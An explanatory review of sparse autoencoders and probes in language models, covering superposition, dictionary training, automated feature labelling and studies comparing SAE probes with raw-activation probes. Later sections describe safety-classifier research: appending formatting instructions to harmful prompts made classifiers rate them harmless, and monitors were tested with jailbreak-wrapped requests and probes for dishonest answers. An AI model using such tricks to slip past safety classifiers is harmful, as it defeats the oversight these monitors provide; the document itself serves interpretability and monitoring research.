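# Sparse dictionary methods in language models: discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones

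## How sparse dictionaries work, and the two tasks they are used for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few parts from a very large set, called a *dictionary*. Each part is a *feature* and ideally stands for one *concept*, a property of a text that a person can put into words, such as "mentions dogs". SAEs learn their dictionaries from unlabelled data, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for. Researchers use SAEs for two tasks: finding concepts that nobody has listed, and detecting a concept that somebody has named. SAEs have a mixed record, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) trace to the difference between these tasks in *Position*.

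### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the *activation*, which is usually several thousand numbers long. Later layers compute from these vectors, so whatever the model has inferred about the text so far must be somewhere in them.

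The obvious place to look for a concept is a single entry of the vector, a neuron. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reported that clean matches between neurons and concepts seemed rare in large language models, though some researchers now dispute this. Many neurons respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs. The usual alternative is to look for *directions*. On this view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own arrow in the space of activations, and the activation of a text is roughly the sum of the arrows for the concepts it contains, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present:

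x ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ

Here x is the activation, the a's are the concept directions and the s's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. Its activation should contain a direction for tennis, one for each player, one for events in England, one for decisive victories, and so on, but none for algebraic geometry.

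It is still unclear how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers in addition problems on a spiral, which is evidence against the strong form. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute. Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how one defines it. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell white pieces from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. An SAE assumes that concepts are straight directions. It can still represent a curved shape, but the dictionary splits the curve into separate pieces,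 as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, so a layer a few thousand dimensions wide probably has too few for all the concepts in language. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. In *superposition*, a network uses these directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, concepts can interfere: a text that contains one concept looks slightly as if it contained another too. Such interference is rare when most concepts are absent from most texts, so the benefit of representing more concepts outweighs the harm.

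Elhage and colleagues observed this in tiny networks trained to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

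*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if no text expresses more than k concepts at once, a layer needs only on the order of k² log m neurons to store m concepts so that a weighted sum of the neurons recovers each one to within a small fixed error. For a fixed k, the number of concepts that fit therefore grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Non-linear readout needs even fewer neurons, on the order of k log(m/k). These results show that such storage is possible, but they do not establish that trained language models store concepts this way. Elhage and colleagues were also unsure how much of their toy results would carry over.

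### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few arrows, one would like to run the sum backwards and recover the arrows and their strengths. In a trained model both are unknown. An SAE estimates them together, from a large sample of activations, in two steps. The *encoder* turns an activation x with d numbers into a longer vector z with n numbers, one for each feature:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

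The matrix E has one row per feature. Multiplying by it measures how well the activation lines up with each row. The vectors b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. What remains in z are the strengths of the features. A feature with a strength above zero is active, or "fires". The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small:

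L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so pushes most features to zero. The constant λ weights the penalty against the error, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The average number of features active on one input is the *L0* of the dictionary, typically tens or hundreds out of thousands or millions.

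Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, popularised a version that needs no penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

The loss is then just the squared error, and K sets the L0 directly. Another common design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this design.

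A low loss does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active feature per input could rebuild every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure. Large dictionaries also waste capacity on dead features, which stop firing during training. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, while 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million features trained with them.

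A *transcoder* has the same two steps as an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE rebuilds the vector it was given. This makes transcoders useful for tracing computation. The direct effect of one active feature on another in a later layer is the strength of the earlier feature times the overlap between its direction and the later feature's encoder row. The overlap depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. Shi and colleagues stress that this product describes the transcoder, and describes the language model only to the extent that the transcoder is a good copy. The product also leaves out how the model's attention determined which tokens to combine.

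### A worked example

An example with two dimensions and three features shows how the parts work. The features represent "mentions dogs", "asks a question" and "mentions money", and their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For simplicity, the encoder's rows equal these directions, b is zero, and every entry of c is −0.1.

Suppose the headline "Stray Dog Walks Forty Miles Home" gives the activation x = (0.9, 0.1). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, adds the offset and sets any negative results to zero.

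| Feature | Direction · x | After the offset | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions dogs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| asks a question | −0.36 | −0.46 | 0 |
| mentions money | −0.54 | −0.64 | 0 |

So z = (0.8, 0, 0), and one feature is active. The decoder returns 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0). The remaining error is (0.1, 0.1), and its squared length is 0.02. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.16 and the loss is 0.18.

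A dog strength of 0.9 would have rebuilt the activation better, leaving an error of (0, 0.1), with squared length 0.01. But the penalty would be 0.18 and the loss 0.19. The L1 penalty thus makes strengths slightly too small, a bias known as shrinkage. A TopK encoder with K = 1 and no offset would keep the full 0.9, but some error would remain because the dog direction has no component in the second coordinate. In a real SAE, this leftover error appears in no feature and may be noise or contain concepts that the dictionary lacks.

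In "Is Your Dog Bored?", the dog and question concepts are both present at strength 1, and their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives 0.4 for each of them and 0 for money. These are the right features, but at less than half their strength, because the two directions partly cancel each other. (A real SAE learns E and D separately and can make up for some of this.) If all three concepts are present equally, their directions sum to (0, 0), which is also the activation of a headline with none of them, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

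Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three arrows for red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon land on exactly the same point of the plane. Sparsity makes the sum reversible. If every colour may mix at most two of the three, each point belongs to only one colour, though this excludes salmon and white.

### Putting labels on features

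A trained SAE yields a numbered list of features without names, so someone has to find out that, for instance, feature 12274 of one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B responds to mentions of living rooms. People cannot do this by hand for millions of features, so *automated interpretation* uses a language model instead. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) first did this for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then helped to grade it, and OpenAI released the descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2.

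Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of the procedure for SAEs. They first ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and its SAE and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then gave a second language model, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature had fired, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One feature fired on "return", "retreat", "circle back" and "regression", and the explainer described it as covering words for movement or change, often a return to an earlier state. This stage cost about $200 per million features.

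A third step grades the description. Another model, the scorer, gets the description and a mixture of passages, on some of which the feature fired. In the original method, *simulation*, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the grade is the correlation with the true strengths. Paulo and colleagues added cheaper tests. In one, the scorer decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In another, *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. (They call the whole-passage test "detection", but it grades a description, not a classifier for a concept that a user has chosen.)

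The label depends on which passages are used to write it. Descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations tend to be crisp but too narrow, while passages sampled evenly across all strengths can lead to descriptions that are too broad. Some features are also hard to describe by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple trigger. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a newer approach that uses no passages. They insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model that they have trained to put such directions into words.

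High scores can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every "stop" was plainly too broad but still got a high simulation score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for ways to pass the test without any description. The fuzzing data covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small and came from Neuronpedia, a public site that stores SAE features and their labels. A rule that only counted the marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative items) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. On ordinary text cut at random points, which removes the position shortcut, one scorer's simulations correlated with the true activity at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when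 Chen shuffled them. Labels do carry information, but a high score from a standard pipeline is weak evidence unless one knows how a rule that ignores the descriptions would score on the same items.

### What people hoped for in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 researchers reported that SAEs trained on small language models gave features with short, plain meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. In 2024 a team at Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for deception, sycophancy and security flaws in code. They also found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up steered the model's answers towards the bridge. Gao and colleagues trained their 16 million features on GPT-4's activations because they reasoned that a dictionary must be very large to recover all the relevant features. Even this dictionary was far from complete. When the SAE's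 reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Still, many expected that a readable inventory of a model's concepts would soon help with monitoring and controlling it.

### Detection and discovery

Suppose an editor has a file of 10,000 news headlines, each with the number of clicks it received. In *detection*, the editor supplies a concept, such as "mentions dogs", and gets back an answer or a score for each headline. In *discovery*, the editor asks which concepts predict clicks, without supplying a list of concepts, and gets back the concepts themselves.

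The standard tool for detection inside a model is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. The editor labels a few hundred headlines as "dog" or "not dog", runs them through a language model and collects an activation for each, often the one at the last token. Logistic regression then finds a weight for every entry of the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for dog headlines and low for the rest. An *SAE probe* uses dictionary features instead of the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that encodes the activations, picks the features whose average strength differs most between the two groups of headlines (for example, 16 or 128 features), and trains the classifier on those alone. The simplest variant has no classifier and just measures the strength of a single feature that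 tracks dogs.

A probe gives each example a score, and a cut-off turns those scores into yes-or-no answers. The *AUC* measures how well the probe ranks examples, without needing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two dog headlines score 0.9 and 0.4, and three headlines on other topics score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a dog headline and another headline, only the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

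Another important measure of a single feature is its *sensitivity*, or recall in many papers, which is the share of concept-containing texts on which it fires. A dog feature that fires on half of the dog headlines and on no others has no false positives, but its sensitivity is only 0.5. Its AUC is 0.75, because the dog headlines it misses tie with all the non-dog headlines at zero, and a tie counts as half. The feature's label gives little indication of these misses, because the explainer wrote it from passages on which the feature fired.

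For discovery, the editor starts from the same activations but needs no concept labels. The SAE turns the file into a table with a row for each headline and a column for each feature. The editor compares every column with the clicks, keeps the few that predict them best, and only then looks at what those features mean. If automated interpretation describes one of them as "expresses surprise", the editor has a hypothesis that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. Among thousands of columns, some will match the clicks by luck, and the description may also be wrong. The editor therefore has a person or a language model mark which new headlines express surprise, and checks whether those got more clicks. This check uses the description and no longer needs the feature.

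Discovery is often said to find "unknown" concepts, by which Peng and colleagues mean that the person asking cannot name in advance the concept that answers the question. For example, every editor is familiar with surprise, and the language model may well represent it, but the editor did not know that surprise, out of thousands of candidates, is associated with clicks.

The same dictionary can be used for both discovery and detection. Detection starts from a concept that somebody has already chosen, as does steering a model towards a named topic, while discovery looks for concepts that nobody has specified. For example, once an editor has discovered that surprise predicts clicks, counting the headlines that express surprise in next month's file is a detection task. A probe on the raw activations or a plain request to a language model is enough for that.

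## Detection test: probes on 113 labelled datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues published the broadest early test of SAEs for detection at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and tested whether probes built on SAE features outperformed probes built on raw activations. On average, the SAE probes did not, even under the conditions that should have suited them best.

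Nobody has the true list of concepts that a language model uses, so nobody can check a dictionary against it, and researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that if SAE features really are the model's concepts, they should help with some practical task whose results anyone can measure. They chose detection because its results can be checked against labels.

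### Tasks, features and baselines

Some of the tasks are easy, such as telling whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Others involve judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy, whether ChatGPT or a person wrote a passage, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

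The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each text, Kantamneni and colleagues took the activation at the last token, by which point the model has read everything, from layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. To choose the features for an SAE probe, they compared each feature's average strength zᵢ on the positive training texts T₁ and on the negative ones T₀:

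gapᵢ = | (average of zᵢ over T₁) − (average of zᵢ over T₀) |

A dog feature with an average strength of 0.60 on dog headlines and 0.02 on the rest has a gap of 0.58. The k features with the largest gaps go into a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Probes with k = 128 are more accurate than probes with k = 16 but harder to inspect.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) points out a weakness in this formula. Features differ in scale, so the formula can rank a feature that fires strongly everywhere above a weaker one that separates the classes better. The paper reports that Kantamneni and colleagues found that correcting for scale helps when k is below 32 and makes little difference above that. The lack of correction may therefore have made the 16-feature probes somewhat worse, but it should not have affected the 128-feature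 probes.

The dictionaries had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. In a preliminary comparison, width made little difference, but dictionaries with a higher L0 gave better probes, so the study used the highest L0 available at each width. These choices were based partly on test results, a small data leak that would favour the SAEs if it had any effect.

Against the SAE probes stood five methods that work on the raw activation:

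- logistic regression, with an L2 penalty that keeps all the weights small;
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activation to its main directions of variation;
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training texts;
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, here a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

Each method had ten possible settings. The setting with the best AUC on validation data, which are examples held back from training, was selected, and its final score came from separate test data.

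### The quiver of arrows

With this many probes, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some task by luck. Anyone who picks the winner by its test score will then report an advantage that a real user could not have obtained, because a real user has to choose before seeing the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two users. One has a "quiver" holding only the five baseline methods. The other has the same five plus the SAE probes. Both pick whichever method has the highest validation AUC on the task, and only then look at the test AUC of their pick. The value of SAE probes is the difference:

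gain = test AUC of the pick from the larger quiver − test AUC of the pick from the smaller quiver

Suppose logistic regression is the best baseline on the front-page task, with 0.80 on validation and 0.79 on the test. An SAE probe gets 0.81 on validation but 0.77 on the test. The second user switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02. If the SAE probe had scored 0.78 on validation, the second user would have ignored it and the gain would have been zero. (These numbers are made up.)

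Adding several SAE probes at once gives them more chances to do well on validation data by accident, which would lower the second user's results. The paper acknowledges this, but the best SAE probe was still behind the best baseline in a direct comparison.

### Where SAEs should have helped

The researchers did not expect SAE probes to beat probes on raw activations when clean training data are plentiful. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation, and a probe on the raw activation can learn whatever direction separates the classes. The researchers expected SAE probes to compare better when good training data are scarce.

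An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so logistic regression can separate ten labelled headlines into those about dogs and the rest in infinitely many ways, most of which will fail on new headlines. A probe restricted to 16 meaningful features can fit the examples in far fewer wrong ways. The restriction should also make it harder to fit mistaken labels. If a feature represents the concept itself, it should keep working when the wording changes.

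| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 training examples | two quivers | picked on 14 of 113 tasks; slight fall in average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples, in 20 steps | two quivers | no meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive, in 19 steps | two quivers | no meaningful average gain at any ratio |
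| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped, in 11 steps | logistic regression against one SAE probe | no average gain |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets, 300 shifted examples each | logistic regression against one SAE probe | often worse |

The last two comparisons leave out the quiver because it selects probes by validation score, which is a poor guide when half the labels are wrong or the test texts differ in kind from the validation texts.

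The second user did pick SAE probes in the hard conditions, on up to 40 datasets. With very few examples, many methods had a perfect validation score, and these ties were broken in favour of the SAE. Picking SAE probes still did not help. One likely reason is that the features also have to be selected. With only five positive and five negative headlines, some of the thousands of features will differ greatly between the two groups by chance. Meaningful features are less of a safeguard when the user has to guess which ones are relevant.

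The results were similar in the first four conditions on Llama 3.1 8B, using TopK SAEs from the public Llama Scope collection, although SAE probes did well on a few individual datasets. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance under standard conditions was slightly better with newer designs, but the improvement was smaller than the noise.

In standard conditions, SAE probes often had little room to improve on the baseline. Plain logistic regression already had an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 datasets for which full results are listed. These high scores make the standard comparison a weak test on the easy tasks, but they do not explain why the SAE probes also failed to improve on the baseline on the hard ones.

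It is less clear how much the failure counts against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggest repeating the test on models trained on board games, where researchers know the relevant concepts. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, goes further and disputes that sparse probing tests whether SAEs represent concepts crisply. Whatever the reason for the result, the comparison is still direct evidence of how well SAE probes work for someone who just wants a detector.

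### Shifted data and the pruning experiment

In three of the eight shifted datasets, the language of the texts was changed. Three others were about historical figures, with altered names or cartoon characters in the test set. The last two used existing, deliberately difficult versions of a grammar task and an entailment task. The SAE probes, which used a dictionary of 131,000 features, often lost more accuracy on the shifted datasets than logistic regression did.

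The SAE probes may have transferred badly because they used spurious features, which match the labels in the training data but are unrelated to the concept. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks with poor transfer and selected the top eight features for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to put features low if they looked spurious given the shift. The researchers then trained probes on the best-ranked feature alone, on the best two, and so on up to all eight.

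Pruning from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for the entailment task. The paper contradicts itself about the third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician. The main text reports an *increase* of 0.077 after pruning but concludes that the task needs all eight features, which would not follow from an increase. The corresponding figure's caption and the appendix both describe this task as the one where pruning failed, so the 0.077 is presumably a decrease.

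Even the successful cases recovered only a small part of the loss. On the living-room task, the best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French ones, and pruning could not fix this because the feature itself was too narrow. When GPT-4o translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", was sensible but omitted this dependence on language.

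The feature that o1 ranked last, described as responding to scientific experiments and laboratory equipment, nevertheless had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65. Either its description was wrong or the French test set contained some accidental pattern of its own. The paper does not establish which.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, a narrower study, found a similar pattern when using Gemma 2 SAEs to detect whether a question is answerable. Probes on raw activations beat SAE features within each domain, and the features transferred inconsistently to new domains.

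### Finding faults in datasets

People can read the labels of the features an SAE probe uses, an advantage that AUC does not measure. Kantamneni and colleagues looked up the single best feature for each dataset. Many made sense, such as a feature for conspiracy theories and secretive organisations that picked out fake news with an AUC of 0.97. Others exposed a shortcut, such as a feature labelled as responding to strings of numbers that identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78, which suggests that something about the format differed between periods. Some showed that the feature's own label was wrong. For example, the best feature for places in Italy, with an AUC of 0.99, was labelled as responding to the names of researchers.

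In one of the two datasets examined more closely, the task was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a detector trained on these data could score well without learning anything about style.

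They then checked whether they had needed the SAE to find this fault. They ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens it scored highest. These were also mostly punctuation, so the same fault was visible without the SAE.

The second dataset was CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but it also fired on sentences labelled "grammatical". Many of those sentences were in fact ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Logistic regression again found similar sentences, including that one.

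As a check on how common such errors were, three language models judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote was taken as the corrected label. It differed from the original label for 25% of the sentences. Human judges in an earlier check disagreed with 13% of the labels, so some of the 25% may be the language models' own errors. The single feature, a 128-feature SAE probe and logistic regression matched the corrected labels about equally often. On the sentences whose labels had changed, however, the single feature did best, followed by the SAE probe, with logistic regression well behind.

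That looks like the hoped-for robustness to bad labels, because training cannot change a single fixed feature to fit mistakes. But since overall accuracy was about the same, the feature must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right. It would be useful for finding suspicious labels but less useful as a replacement for the probe.

The remaining advantage of SAE probes is convenience. Their features already have labels on Neuronpedia, while inspecting an ordinary probe takes extra work. An SAE probe also separates several patterns in the data, whereas an ordinary probe combines them into one score, and the tokens that score highest may reveal only the most important pattern.

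### From the last token to the whole text

The hope that SAE features would make better classifiers came partly from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tried to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using SAEs whose training data included extra biology text. For each feature, they used its highest activation anywhere in the prompt (*max-pooling*) instead of its activation on the last token.

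With max-pooling, features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic test sets. The largest gap was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where the features had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90. On prompts written by people, raw activations were slightly ahead. The team called raw activations a strong baseline and asked readers to treat the findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

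Bricken and colleagues also found that a feature counting heavily towards "harmless" fired on instructions for academic formatting, such as a word count or a request for italics. They appended each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all 900 results as harmless. Polite phrases they had found by inspecting raw activations were much less effective at changing the ratings. The dictionary thus helped to find a weakness in the raw-activation classifier, which did not use the dictionary, and this is closer to discovery than to detection.

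Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the good detection results depended on a weak comparison. Max-pooling suits SAE features because each feature has a meaning of its own. A single entry of a raw activation generally does not, so taking the maximum of each entry across tokens stitches together a vector from unrelated parts. Bricken and colleagues had treated both sides this way. A fairer baseline lets the probe learn which tokens to look at:

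score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), with w = softmax(x₁ · q, x₂ · q, …)

In this *attention probe*, xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, and the learned vector v measures the concept.

On a random sample of datasets, SAE probes at the last token beat the last-token baseline in 2.2% of cases. With max-pooling, they won in 19.6%. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention probes and each side chose between its last-token and pooled versions by validation score. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore disappeared, though the counts are small. The paper gives the sample size as 60 datasets, but its results table has 46, and the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 out of 46.

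They also tried recording only whether each pooled feature exceeded a threshold, a suggestion from another group that had reported good results for SAE probes. The change made the probes worse.

### A personal-data detector at Rakuten

The best-known counterexample comes from industry. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents, and it built a detector with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Nam Nguyen, Myra Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. This account comes from the two companies that built the detector, and both have a stake in its success.

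The team could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained on synthetic ones in English and Japanese and tested on real data from Rakuten. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran alongside the main model and supplied an activation for every token, and a classifier decided whether the token was part of a personal detail. The SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on both English and Japanese text. The main measure was recall, counted per personal detail and not per token.

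SAE probes beat both ordinary and attention probes on the real messages, and their recall fell much less from synthetic to real data. They were also generally more robust to deliberately corrupted labels. The main exception was English-only data, where ordinary probes did better within the training distribution.

Goodfire had not expected this and offers several possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than those in earlier studies. The dictionary was 8 times as wide as the activation, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, and a smaller dictionary may keep concepts from splitting into narrow features. The detector worked token by token instead of judging whole texts. Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The language of the SAE's training text may also matter, since the living-room feature did not fire on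 French. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

The detector reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the team simply prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, and is high only if both are.) Cost was also part of the case for the detector, which was about 10 times cheaper than asking GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than asking Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. But a probe on raw activations would be just as cheap, as Goodfire acknowledges, so the only reason to add an SAE is the better transfer to real messages.

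DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team fine-tuned to do the task without a probe, matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover a personal detail exactly and beat them when covering half of it was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are more flexible than fine-tuning because, once the probed model is running, each additional probe takes almost no extra compute and leaves the existing ones unchanged. That argument also applies to raw-activation probes.

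The Rakuten result is still an exception to the general pattern, and on a practical task. It shows that an SAE probe can be worth trying when the training data are artificial and the deployment data are not. However, it is only one task, and Kantamneni and colleagues also found individual datasets on which SAE probes performed better.

### Comparisons from 2026

Tyagi and Heimersheim presented their paper at a workshop in 2025 and posted it in October 2026. They studied more extreme scarcity, with 1 to 10 positive examples and many negative ones, as when someone has caught a model misbehaving only a few times. They trained linear, attention and SAE probes, along with a simple probe that compares a text's activation with the averages for positive and negative examples. They tested whether the probes could detect spam with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B.

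Using all the available negatives, rather than only as many as the positives, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. On spam, this gain did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages. Tyagi and Heimersheim draw no general conclusion in favour of SAE probes, but they saw one difference on spam. When they added positive examples written by a language model, SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many positives, while the gains of linear probes tapered off and the simple comparison probe got much worse. SAE probes may therefore tolerate repetitive synthetic data better, which would fit the Rakuten result.

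In November 2026, Delisle and Tan published a more direct comparison in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained their own SAEs on eight models and tested probes on four text classification tasks: two on the sentiment of reviews, one on news topics and one on emotions. They averaged both the SAE features and the raw activations over up to 64 tokens, so neither method used more of the text than the other. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

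| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 59.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

Probes on the raw activation were more accurate than probes on selected SAE features in all eight models, by 5 to 7 points with 20 features and by 1 to 4 points with 100. The selected features were still useful, since 20 random features from the Gemma 2 9B dictionary reached only 47%. Delisle and Tan mainly studied a different problem, in which a few very large activation values distort SAE training. Correcting it changed the average accuracy with 20 features by less than one point in every model. Their dictionaries were small, with four features per activation entry, and were trained on only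 5 million tokens, so larger public SAEs might come closer to the raw activation.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a protein model, helps to explain why using more features narrows the gap. The concepts were structural elements such as helices and strands. In the main part of the network, a raw-activation probe detected strands with an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.51 for the best single feature. For helices, the scores were 0.85 and 0.73. But a probe on all the SAE features recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1. The dictionary contained most of the information, but it was spread over many features, and finding the right combination required the same labelled examples that an ordinary probe needs.

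## Detection test: harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on one task, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the work in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, a post of informal research notes. A linear probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike its training data, and the SAE probes did worse. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this post and the study on 113 datasets, so the two are not fully independent.

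The team had built Gemma Scope and put much of its effort into SAEs. It reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as telling whether a model is deceptive, they should already be competitive with simpler methods on some useful task. Monitoring for harmful requests seemed a good candidate because a monitor must catch requests disguised in ways its designers have not seen, and the team expected SAE probes to transfer to these better than raw-activation probes.

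### Prompts and jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues probed the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. They took harmful training prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and questions. To make both kinds harder to recognise, they gave some harmful prompts *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also created harmless prompts that look harmful by setting an innocent task on harmful text, such as counting its words. They labelled prompts by the user's intent, so a jailbreak prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied.

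For the out-of-distribution test, the team changed both the datasets and the disguises.

| | Training distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | three role-playing prompts and a machine-generated suffix | two other jailbreak prompts from the internet |
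| Innocent tasks | count the words; ignore one numbered instruction | repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |

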